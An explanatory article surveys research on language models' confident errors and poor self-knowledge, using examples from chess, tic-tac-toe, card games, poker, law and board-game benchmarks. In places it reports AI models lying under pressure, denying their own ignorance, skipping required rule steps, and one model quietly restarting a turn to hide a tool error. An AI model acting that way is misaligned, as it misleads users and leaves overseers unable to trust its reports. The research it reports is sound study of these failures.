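# How language models overestimate their own knowledge of rules and facts

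## What it means for a model to know the limits of its knowledge

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, and some of the answers are false. People who are unsure usually show it, with a pause or an "I think", but a language model often doesn't, so its false answers read just like its true ones. Research on this problem concerns self-knowledge, a model's ability to tell which questions or tasks it will get right. The term doesn't imply consciousness. Here, knowing a rule just means answering questions about it reliably, and a model's knowledge boundary is the line between what it can answer reliably and what it can't.

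By 2025, leading systems matched or beat experts on many standard tests, from undergraduate law exams to graduate-level science questions, but still sometimes gave false information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that developers have improved accuracy on plain factual questions mostly by increasing the number of facts models know, and much less by improving models' awareness of what they don't know. They conjecture that this awareness is inherently hard to improve. If they are right, a stronger model makes fewer errors but may be no better at warning users about those that remain.

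### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Given some text, it computes which pieces of text are likely to come next, and it produces an answer by repeatedly picking one and adding it. It acquires this skill in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers run an immense quantity of text through it and adjust the weights when it predicts the next piece badly. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false. The model gets only examples of fluent language, as OpenAI points out in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), so it is trained to predict a muddled forum post about a game in the same way as an accurate rulebook.

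Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample answers and reward outputs that people prefer or that an automatic check finds correct. Much of an assistant's manner comes from this stage. Models straight out of pretraining rarely express doubt, because the writers of their training text mostly sounded sure of themselves. Yona and colleagues conclude that models need deliberate further training to learn to say "I am not entirely sure."

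Researchers call an answer closed-book when the model relies only on its trained weights, with no search engine, rulebook or other document to consult. Commercial chatbots can often use other sources. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with web access and other software. A search would settle many questions of fact, but something has to trigger it. A model with no sense of its own uncertainty cannot judge when to look something up, or how much weight to give a web page that contradicts what it learned in training. Closed-book questions test that sense most directly, because the model can draw only on its own knowledge.

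### One question and four replies

In chess, if a pawn advances two squares on its first move and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as though it had advanced only one. The international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) allow this capture, called en passant, only on the move immediately after the two-square advance. Suppose a learner asks a chatbot whether the capture can wait a move. The replies below are invented.

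| Kind of reply | Invented wording |
|---|---|
| Right | "No. You have to capture on the very next move, or you lose the right to." |
| Openly unsure | "I don't know whether the capture can wait. Check the official Laws of Chess." |
| Wrong and confident | "Yes. You can capture on any later move, as long as the pawns still stand side by side." |
| Wrong, with an assurance | The same wrong answer and, when the learner asks whether the model really knows the rule, "Yes, I know the en passant rule well." |

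The openly unsure reply is an abstention, in which the model declines to answer. The wrong and confident reply is a confident error, a false answer with no sign of doubt. The assurance in the last row is a denial of ignorance, in which the model, when asked directly or corrected, claims to know or understand something it doesn't. Some replies fall in between, such as "I think it can wait, but I'm not certain", which is wrong but warns the learner to check. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) group such hedged answers with abstentions as expressed uncertainty. They regard the unhedged error as more dangerous because it gives the reader no cue to check.

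Most of the literature calls false output "hallucination", a term that is too broad. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so.

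A model's accuracy does not show how often it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22%, which suggests they knew about equally much. But o4-mini answered 75% wrongly and abstained on 1%, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%.

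An experiment by Kim and colleagues distinguishes a model's lack of knowledge from its failure to admit that lack. They took factual questions that two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had failed to answer, and asked them again with different wordings and instructions. In more than 60% of the failures, at least one variant produced the right answer, so one wrong reply does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. When every instruction demanded an answer, another 36% of the failures stayed wrong in every variant with no sign of doubt, and the models expressed uncertainty in only 2%. The researchers then added one instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The consistently confident errors fell to 4% and the cases with some expression of uncertainty rose to 32%, although the models' knowledge had not changed. The result is weaker than it looks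 in one respect, because a single expression of doubt among all the variants was enough to move a question from one group to the other. It still shows that the models could express doubt about many of their confident errors when an instruction invited them to.

A model that makes a confident error about chess and then denies its ignorance has made a second false claim, this one about itself. The denial is particularly harmful because people who cannot judge the answer themselves will naturally check it by asking, "are you sure you know this?" Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, that Claude should acknowledge "its own uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant". It adds that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the document.

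### Honest mistakes and lies

A model that confidently misstates the en passant rule because it learned the wrong version in training is not lying. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Whether someone has lied therefore depends on what they believed, whatever the facts turn out to be. Someone who wrongly announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied if he believed it. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner invents a hiding place for his comrade to mislead his guards, and he has lied even though the comrade happens to be there. The model that misstates the chess rule has made what Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake, an error in which a model is wrong and shows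 no uncertainty even internally. They think only more knowledge can fix such errors.

Researchers need a stand-in for belief to apply the distinction to a machine. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. The researchers first put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and count a lie only if the statement made under pressure contradicts the neutral answers. If the model lacks the knowledge or its neutral answers disagree with each other, they record "no belief" rather than a lie.

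Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A model can therefore become more knowledgeable but less faithful in reporting what it knows. However, the prompts were designed to tempt models to lie, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would lie when asked a plain question about chess.

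The "no belief" category matters more for such questions. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, the chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. It did the same with his birthday. By the MASK test, the chatbot had no belief about either, so it neither lied nor made an honest mistake in the strict sense, which requires a settled belief that is wrong. These are errors a model could warn about, because asking the same question twice reveals the inconsistency.

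A model that denies its ignorance can be lying only if something inside it registers the gap in its knowledge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, notes that methods for examining a model's internal workings can in some cases determine what it assesses as true or false. Where they cannot, honesty has no workable definition for the system. "Denial of ignorance" therefore describes the model's behaviour and leaves open whether it had any internal sign that it was wrong.

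### Isolated facts and rules

A person's birthday can't be worked out from anything else about them, so a model that has not retained it can only guess or abstain. In OpenAI's example, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs from enough labelled photographs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph. Spelling and matching brackets, by contrast, follow regular patterns, and large models rarely get them wrong. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a pretrained model that predicts text well must invent some arbitrary facts like birthdays, for statistical reasons related to how rarely those facts appear.

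A rule applies to many cases, so it tends to appear in many texts. Beginners' chess books state the en passant rule, and game records show it in use. One would expect a model to learn it the way it learns spelling, so a confident error about a well-documented rule is more puzzling than an invented birthday. But rules can also be arbitrary or poorly documented, as birthdays often are. Nobody could deduce from how the other pieces move that an en passant capture must be made immediately, and the rules of an obscure board game may appear in so few texts that they are almost as hard for a model to learn as birthdays.

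Getting a rule wrong does more damage than getting a birthday wrong, because it spoils every answer that depends on the rule, including answers to questions that don't mention it. For example, a model might believe that an en passant capture can be delayed, when it must be made immediately. The model would then think that a pawn that had advanced two squares stayed in danger for as long as an enemy pawn stood beside it. It would misjudge which moves are legal and which pawns are safe, even if it reasoned correctly from the false rule. A learner who followed its advice in a tournament could make an illegal move. Under the FIDE laws, the first illegal move gives the opponent two extra minutes, and the second normally loses the game.

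The learner is also the person least able to notice a model's errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that false answers often match correct ones in tone and fluency, which makes them hard for non-experts to detect. In the experiments in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators recognised errors less often as the answers became more fluent and plausible. Computer engineering students in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly reported catching errors in coding and technical topics, where they had the background. The study's inference that they missed subtler errors in unfamiliar fields is plausible, but its data cover only the errors they noticed.

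Asking for more detail is a poor defence against wrong answers. People tend to trust longer answers more, even when they are less accurate. In an earlier user study, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on the wrong ones. A learner who receives the wrong en passant rule with a worked example and strategic advice may therefore feel more confident in it, although the added detail doesn't make the rule more likely to be correct.

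This raises the questions of what models do when asked about a rule or fact beyond their knowledge, how researchers can measure whether a model was in a position to tell that it had passed that boundary, and why false confidence persists even though developers want to remove it and train their models to be truthful. The measurements rest on two properties of confidence. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

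## Rules that models misstate with confidence

False claims about board game rules are easy to check against the rulebook. In an early case, from Digital Trends' *chatgpt board game night*, a player asked ChatGPT about a game's "hunt pool". The chatbot correctly answered that the dice don't go into the pool, but wrongly said that players add hunt tiles every turn. The writer complained that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong. The correct half of the answer makes the false half easier to believe, so a chatbot with no information about the game might have misled the player less.

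### A quarter turn of the tic-tac-toe board

Claims about tic-tac-toe are easier for most people to check than claims about hunt tiles. In early 2025 Gary Smith, an economics professor at Pomona College, told four chatbots about a new version, "90-degree tic-tac-toe", in which the players rotate the three-by-three grid a quarter turn to the right before they start. An empty grid looks the same after the turn. Rows become columns, columns become rows, and the diagonals swap places, so the winning lines are the same and the new game is identical to ordinary tic-tac-toe.

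Smith then asked whether it would be better to rotate the grid to the right or to the left, and which would be harder for expert players. His exchanges appeared on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog under the title *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*. OpenAI's o1 model, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot all picked the left rotation as harder, with DeepSeek reasoning that it would break experts' "muscle memory". Google's Gemini Flash didn't choose a direction, but predicted that long-time players might need some time to readjust. The replies include hedges such as "likely" and "might", but the doubt is about which rotation is harder. An early remark in o1's reply that the gameplay might remain the same was not developed. None of the four replies stated that the direction made no difference.

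GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did better on the mathematics. Futurism reported that it correctly told Smith that every winning line maps onto another, so the rotated game is identical for a perfect player. It then added that "for humans, the story is different", because the rotation might change how people scan the board for threats. But the rotated board looks the same as the original, so people would have no reason to scan it differently. GPT-5 offered to draw the rotated boards to show the effect, but the picture was garbled and full of typos.

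Smith's wording encouraged the mistake, because asking which rotation is harder implies that one of them is. One reader of the blog argued that an assistant trained to be helpful will go along with a trick question. But when a reader asked ChatGPT the same questions and requested concise replies, it answered that a rotation in either direction "keeps the game identical". Two readers tried OpenAI's o3-mini. For one, it explained the symmetry straight away. For the other, it gave much the same answers as Smith's chatbots and acknowledged the symmetry only after going through the winning positions.

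In the GPT-5 exchange, Smith may have used a weaker model, because OpenAI offered several under that name and gave free ChatGPT users a weaker one by default. The stronger version, after 27 seconds of reasoning, pointed out that an empty board looks the same when rotated. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rivals of GPT-5 at the time, also recognised that the "new" game was the same as the old one.

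The transcripts show that widely used chatbots gave confident nonsense about a game whose rules they could recite, but not how often, because Smith had no reason to publish exchanges in which a chatbot answered correctly. The differences between users also suggest that the models had the knowledge. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that their models got many factual questions right after a change of wording.

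### Card games and court cases

The trading card game Magic: The Gathering is a harder test because thousands of its cards have text that modifies the general rules. Donald_Wu complained in a Google forum post, *Incorrect output while searching for a Magic*, that Gemini had given him a wrong ruling on how particular cards interact. He suspected that the model relied on online discussions instead of the official rules. His post names neither the cards nor the ruling, so readers can't check the complaint. In April 2026 the Magic website Draftsim also warned that a general chatbot such as Google's can get rules questions very wrong, and said it was reasonable to expect more from a specialised rules bot. Both are players' judgements, and neither includes an error rate.

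Poker players have documented models' errors more thoroughly, though these errors are usually about the cards on the table. Models' training text contains plenty of poker strategy books, forum discussions and expert commentary. Yet *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that, without extra guidance, even leading models play far below expert level. It suggests that a major obstacle may be keeping track of the game and choosing valid actions, more than a lack of strategic knowledge. Rocking Robots' *llms sit down at the poker table and show their limits* describes models that misstated their own hand, misread the shared cards or got the size of a bet wrong, and then used the mistake to justify an aggressive move. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*, the bluffs in that tournament often came from misread hands, so they weren't true bluffs, which are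 deliberate bets on weak hands.

The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) observed that a model that misreads its cards in poker when it first receives them usually carries the mistake through the rest of the hand. Earlier models such as GPT-4 got their own cards completely wrong. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) also traces bad moves to false premises. In one of its examples, a model misjudged a hand that a calculator rates as fairly strong, with an expected share of about 60% of the pot.

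Recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are clearly better at poker. The GTO Wizard researchers attribute much of their remaining weakness to strategy, because the models treat each hand in isolation, which makes them predictable. Misreading a card is a different failure from misstating a rule, though a beginner who asks for advice may not notice either.

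A false statement about a legal case can mislead in the same way as a false rule. In 2023 SCOTUSblog, a website about the US Supreme Court, asked ChatGPT 50 questions and got only 21 correct answers. Some of the others contained invented facts. One answer stated that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the decision that gave same-sex couples in the United States a constitutional right to marry, when she had joined the majority. SCOTUSblog's *We're not there to provide entertainment. We're there to decide cases* reports that ChatGPT no longer made this mistake in a retest more than two years later.

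One corrected answer doesn't show that models have become reliable on law in general. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany tested models more broadly with HalluHard, a set of 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions after each one to imitate a real conversation. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* (February 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 gave incorrect information in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the rates were 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it. These averages cover all four fields, so the rate for legal questions alone may differ.

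In HalluHard, search reduced errors on research questions but didn't eliminate them. Opus 4.5 cited sources that didn't exist, or got the citation wrong, in 38.6% of cases without search and 7% with it. The rate at which the cited source failed to support the claim fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Ginsburg error was of this second kind, because the case was real but the chatbot misreported what happened in it.

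### Five board games, with and without the rulebook

Stories like these don't show whether a model went wrong because it didn't know the rule. A fair test needs many questions with known answers, and a comparison between a model that has the rules in front of it and the same model working from memory. *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, LudoBench. Its 638 questions are about five board games, which range from Kingdomino, with four pages of rules, to the second edition of Pax Renaissance, with 44. The researchers counted 35 separate rules in Kingdomino and 247 in Pax Renaissance.

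Each question comes with one or more pictures of a game in progress. The researchers excluded hidden information and chance so that every question has one correct answer, and they wrote questions at three levels of difficulty. In Kingdomino, for example, players build a kingdom from tiles, and each connected area of one terrain scores its number of squares times its number of crowns. A second-level question might ask for the score of a kingdom in the picture, which requires the model to know the scoring rule and see which squares are connected.

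Nine models, including GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the questions at all three levels. For comparison, three students with hobby-level experience of games answered the same questions.

| Level | Kingdomino example | Nine models, average | Hobby players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the board | How many crowns are in the picture? | 63% | 96.7% |
| Applying the rules | How many points does the kingdom score? | 36% | 89.1% |
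| Planning ahead | Which new tile would add the most points? | 8% | 82.2% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the students could always consult the full rulebook, while the model averages combine results with no rulebook, with its text, and with pictures of its pages. But the rulebook made less difference than one might expect. The text helped every model, most of all Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, whose overall accuracy rose by nearly 7%. Overall accuracy includes the first level, where nobody needs the rules, so these gains understate the benefit for questions about rules. Pictures of the pages helped the GPT models but made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash worse.

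Much of the difficulty also comes from the pictures. The models often miscounted pieces or misread rotated ones even when no rule was involved. This problem doesn't arise when someone asks a chatbot about a rule in plain words.

The researchers checked GPT-4o's answers to 30 second-level questions about Pax Renaissance to distinguish not knowing a rule from failing to use it. They recorded whether the model mentioned the relevant rule and whether its final answer was right.

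| Rulebook supplied | Brought up the relevant rule | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Text | 22 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Pictures of the pages | 27 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

Without the rulebook, GPT-4o mostly didn't know the rules of this game, and three of its four correct answers came without the relevant rule. With the rulebook text, it answered 16 questions correctly. In 8 of the 22 cases where it found the right rule in the text, it still gave a wrong answer, often because it misread the board. More rulebook detail didn't fix that. With pictures of the pages, it found more rules than with the text but gave one fewer correct answer.

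The researchers list mistakes that looked like new rules, in which models invented constraints, transferred a property from one piece to another, or misread the rulebook's symbols. In Kingdomino, for instance, a player's kingdom may not exceed five squares by five. A model asked to count the empty spaces left in one kingdom answered nine, when there were six. The researchers suggest that the model may have drawn the kingdom's borders in the wrong place because of an optional rule that gives a bonus for a castle in the centre.

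LudoBench counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so its scores don't show how many errors were confident. Answers grew from about 100 tokens (pieces of text) at the first level to about 600 at the third, where accuracy was lowest, so longer answers didn't indicate more knowledge. LudoBench also describes cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed doubt and checked its work. This sometimes prevented an error, but it didn't help when the model lost track of the state of the game.

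### Rules that nobody wrote

The invented constraints raise the question of where false rules come from when the true ones are available. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave models complete games without pictures, written in a formal logical language. Each game is a list of facts and rules, and anything that doesn't follow from the list is false. A program can therefore work out the correct result of any move, so nobody has to interpret the rules.

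The researchers tested four models on 35 games. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked out the exact position after one move in 95.6% of cases and after a sequence of five moves in 73.4%. It gave a complete and correct list of the legal moves in a position in 83.9% of cases. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 31.3%, 13.3% and 14.1% on the same tasks. The better models could follow unfamiliar rules but still made errors.

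The written rules of one game, *farmers*, omit something that common sense would require: a player who buys or grows one kind of goods should lose any other kind already held. The models calculated positions as though the missing rules were there. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it correctly pointed out the gap, though it had filled it in without comment while playing.

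The task was to follow the rules as written, and a user who relied on the answer wouldn't learn that the model had changed them. In the model's defense, a person might well read the game as its author evidently meant it. The models also had little chance to mention the change, because they had to reply with a bare list of facts.

Another game, *battlebrushes*, allows movement only up, down, left and right, but models tended to propose diagonal moves as well. The researchers think this may be because the rule on legal moves refers to "adjacent" squares, a term defined in a separate set of rules. The everyday meaning of the word may also contribute, since people often count diagonal neighbours as adjacent.

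A further experiment gives that idea some support. It replaced meaningful names in the game descriptions, such as "capture", without changing the logic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of exact positions after five moves fell from 73.4% to 64.3% when the names became random strings of letters and digits, and to 52.3% when they became unrelated ordinary words such as "chair" and "forest". The model did best with names that matched the rules and worst with familiar words that didn't, which suggests that models rely on a word's usual meaning as well as on the stated rules. That habit could plausibly lead a model to state a false rule for a game that resembles a better-known one but differs in a single rule.

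### How long a weakness lasts

All these results come from particular models, and new models arrive every few months. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford University examined how quickly such results go out of date. They repeated the original experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and classed the finding as expired if the effect at the end of September 2026 was a fifth or less of its size in the original paper.

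By that standard, 22 of the findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had grown stronger. The weaknesses that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average after publication, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which draws on a report in *Nature*. Models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic within about six weeks, while the stereotype of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. The average excludes the 28 findings that hadn't expired, so a given weakness may not be gone in 16 months.

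The findings that no longer hold for recent models were mostly about failures of capability, such as miscounting the letters in a word or missing a fact in the middle of a long text. Invented references have also become rare. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake, whereas the recent models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. Models still make false statements about niche subjects and invent names for software packages, though less often. Errors about the rules of an obscure board game are more like these than like miscounted letters. Models therefore probably make fewer errors about rules in general now, with the remaining errors concentrated in games and laws that few people write about.

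The slow pace of academic publishing makes old results look current. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on the Stanford study, cites an April 2026 paper that found doctoral students better than generative AI at some kinds of exam question. All of that paper's AI answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. LudoBench partly shares this problem. Its analysis of 30 Pax Renaissance answers uses only GPT-4o, and the strongest model in its main results, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from late 2025. Old results still describe what some people encounter, though. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, told *Nature* that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

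Newer models don't always follow rules better than the ones they replace. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (July 2026) tested 22 models as referees in a role-playing game. The rules require a dice roll for certain actions, which the researchers described in persuasive styles that might tempt a referee to skip the roll. On average the models skipped it in about 9% of cases, despite explicit instructions to act as a referee. GPT-5 did so in 14.3%, its successor GPT-5.4 in 18.2% and the later GPT-5.5 in 7.2%. The Claude models were more reliable, at between 3% and 5%, but they didn't improve steadily either. Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 5 did slightly better than both. The test measures whether models follow rules more than whether they know them, because a model can skip a roll without misstating the rule.

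The most recent evidence for Magic comes from *MTG Bench*, a June 2026 test in which models play turns without a rules engine, the software that blocks illegal moves in the game's online versions. Anthropic's Fable 5 correctly played a land card that lets the player look at the top card of the deck, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed a complicated turn. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly put a card back into the deck. GPT-5.5 used an ability called discover, which has a player set aside cards from the top of the deck until a suitable one turns up and then return the rest, but it failed to return them. Both models reported their mistakes afterwards, which the chatbots in Smith's tic-tac-toe exchanges never did unprompted. After an error with one of its tools, Fable 5 tried to restart the turn without saying so, and only the later evaluation caught it. These are selected examples, so they show that recent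 models can notice and admit a broken rule, but not how often they do.

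## Rules and concepts that models state correctly and then misapply

LudoBench showed that GPT-4o sometimes found the right rule in a board game's rulebook and still gave a wrong answer. Stating a rule and following it are separate abilities. Many people ask a chatbot to explain a rule before they rely on its advice, and a correct explanation reassures them, as it would from a human teacher. If they ask whether the model knows the rule, a "yes" is true in the sense that the model can state it, but the model may still misapply it.

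### Why people trust a good definition

An exam covers only a small part of a subject, yet people accept the result as evidence about the rest. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this works for human candidates because people misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single good question exposes the mistake.

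The researchers formalize this argument. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation f assigns f(x) = 1 if it accepts the text x as valid and f(x) = 0 if it doesn't. Exactly one interpretation, c, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold, and M the set that models might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in H that agrees with c on everything in S also agrees with c on everything in X. So a person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept.

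That guarantee covers only the interpretations in H. If M contains a misunderstanding that no person would have, a model can answer every question in S correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. They conclude that exams written for people are valid tests of models if M = H. But it is enough for M to lie inside H, meaning that models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do, because any such misunderstanding would lead to a wrong answer in S.

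"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" opens with an example in which GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, where the first line of a stanza rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Lines ending in "stone", "light", "alone" and "night" would fit. When GPT-4o had to produce text that followed the scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme. Asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

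A mistaken idea of ABAB can't explain all three answers. A person who thought that neighbouring lines should rhyme would write a stanza that way and then approve it. GPT-4o defined the scheme correctly and judged its stanza correctly, but didn't follow the scheme when writing. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers, which goes too far. Someone improvising verse aloud can miss a rhyme and notice the mistake a second later. A language model has a similar limitation, because it can't go back and change a word unless it drafts the stanza in its reasoning first.

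### How often a correct definition fails to help

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; nine concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices; and eleven psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task on every concept it had defined correctly.

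| Task | Example | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme? | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Invent a game in which both players have a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete this haiku, which has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The last two columns differ for classification because the researchers doubled its error rate, reporting 2 × (1 − accuracy). Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so on this scale 1 means chance performance and 0 means a perfect score. The scale is defensible but easy to misread. A reader who takes 0.55 for the share of wrong answers will think the models did worse than chance, when they got nearly three quarters of the questions right.

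Halving the other two columns would also be wrong. The published caption mentions doubling only for classification, and the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, confirm this. Each model generated one example per concept, and only examples that followed a correct definition counted, which left about 30 per model. An error rate of 38% on 30 answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, the figure reported for GPT-4o. If the 38% were a doubled rate, its standard error would be about 14 points.

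The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study, because no people took the tests. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but hand-picked examples don't show how common such errors are. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and many people who could define a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, would struggle to find one in a table of payoffs. The researchers partly concede this when they note that a teacher may not trust a student who recites the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times.

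They tried to answer this objection with a stricter keystone, which required a model to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. Performance on the questions that followed improved only modestly. But a model counted as understanding the concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time will get ten in a row right only about a third of the time, so a model can understand a concept fairly well and still score low on this measure.

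Some tasks also tested more than the concept. A prompt for a literary technique might require the model to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". Models also had to illustrate two biases while avoiding a third, and psychologists hired through a freelancing site judged the results. The questions about classifying biases came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists labelled each post and the majority label counted as correct, so a model could be marked wrong on a question that experts disagreed about. This is less of a problem for the game theory tasks, because programs checked the games that models invented or edited.

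The claim that models fail in ways no human would is therefore unproven. A correct definition from these models was still poor evidence that they would apply the concept correctly. This more modest finding doesn't need a human baseline, because people who consult a chatbot care whether its next answer will be right. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and current ones probably have lower error rates.

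### Models that reject their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models held stable but mistaken ideas or no settled ideas at all. They asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. The researchers also doubled these scores, so the figures here are half the published ones. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so in about 2%. The average across all the models tested was 11%.

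A model can make many errors without often contradicting itself. Qwen2-VL did worst on generation, with 62% of its examples wrong, yet it contradicted itself in only 6 or 7% of cases. It may simply have misunderstood the concepts in a consistent way. GPT-4o's errors look more like the rhyme example, in which the model can detect the mistake when it checks. A second question in a new conversation can reveal that kind of error, as with the invented dissertation titles.

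A broader test started from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam on dozens of subjects. Whenever a model answered a question correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. They also had it write and grade slightly wrong answers, to check that it didn't simply approve everything. In one example, a Claude model correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it.

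When grading their own answers, the models disagreed with themselves in about 31% of cases on average. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because each disagreement means that either the answer or the grade was wrong, and a mistake shared by both goes undetected. This holds only if every disagreement concerns the concept. A badly worded question, or a "wrong" answer that happens to be right, would also count, so the figure is better read as a measure of inconsistency. o3-mini almost never rejected its own examples but disagreed with itself in 33% of cases here, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

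### Three ways to play an illegal move

In chess, a program can check whether any move is legal, so there is no dispute about which moves are errors. But an illegal move can have several causes. The player may not know how a piece moves, may be wrong about where the pieces stand, or may know both and fail to work out what the rules allow, for example by moving a piece and exposing the player's own king to attack.

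GPT-5 knew the rules of chess but was much worse at judging positions. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) put 3,500 questions to 15 models, and 1,100 of them tested basic rules. Models had to list every legal move, say which squares a piece attacked, or give the exact position after up to 15 moves. An answer that left out one legal move scored nothing. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 got 97% of the rule questions right, but only 40% of those that asked how good a position was for White, where guessing among the five options would score 20%. It got 79.3% of the whole test right, against 44.0% without reasoning.

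The researchers then read GPT-5's wrong answers. Some mentioned pieces that weren't on the board or put a knight on the wrong square. Others contained errors about which moves were legal in the middle of a calculation. Sometimes the analysis was sound but the final answer was a different move, and sometimes the answer was that a solvable puzzle had no solution.

Misreading the board was a large part of the problem. The models received each position in FEN, a notation that puts the board on a single line and uses numbers for runs of empty squares. When Wen and colleagues also listed which piece stood where, overall scores improved significantly. The list added no rules or new facts about the position, so it can only have helped by removing the need to decode the notation.

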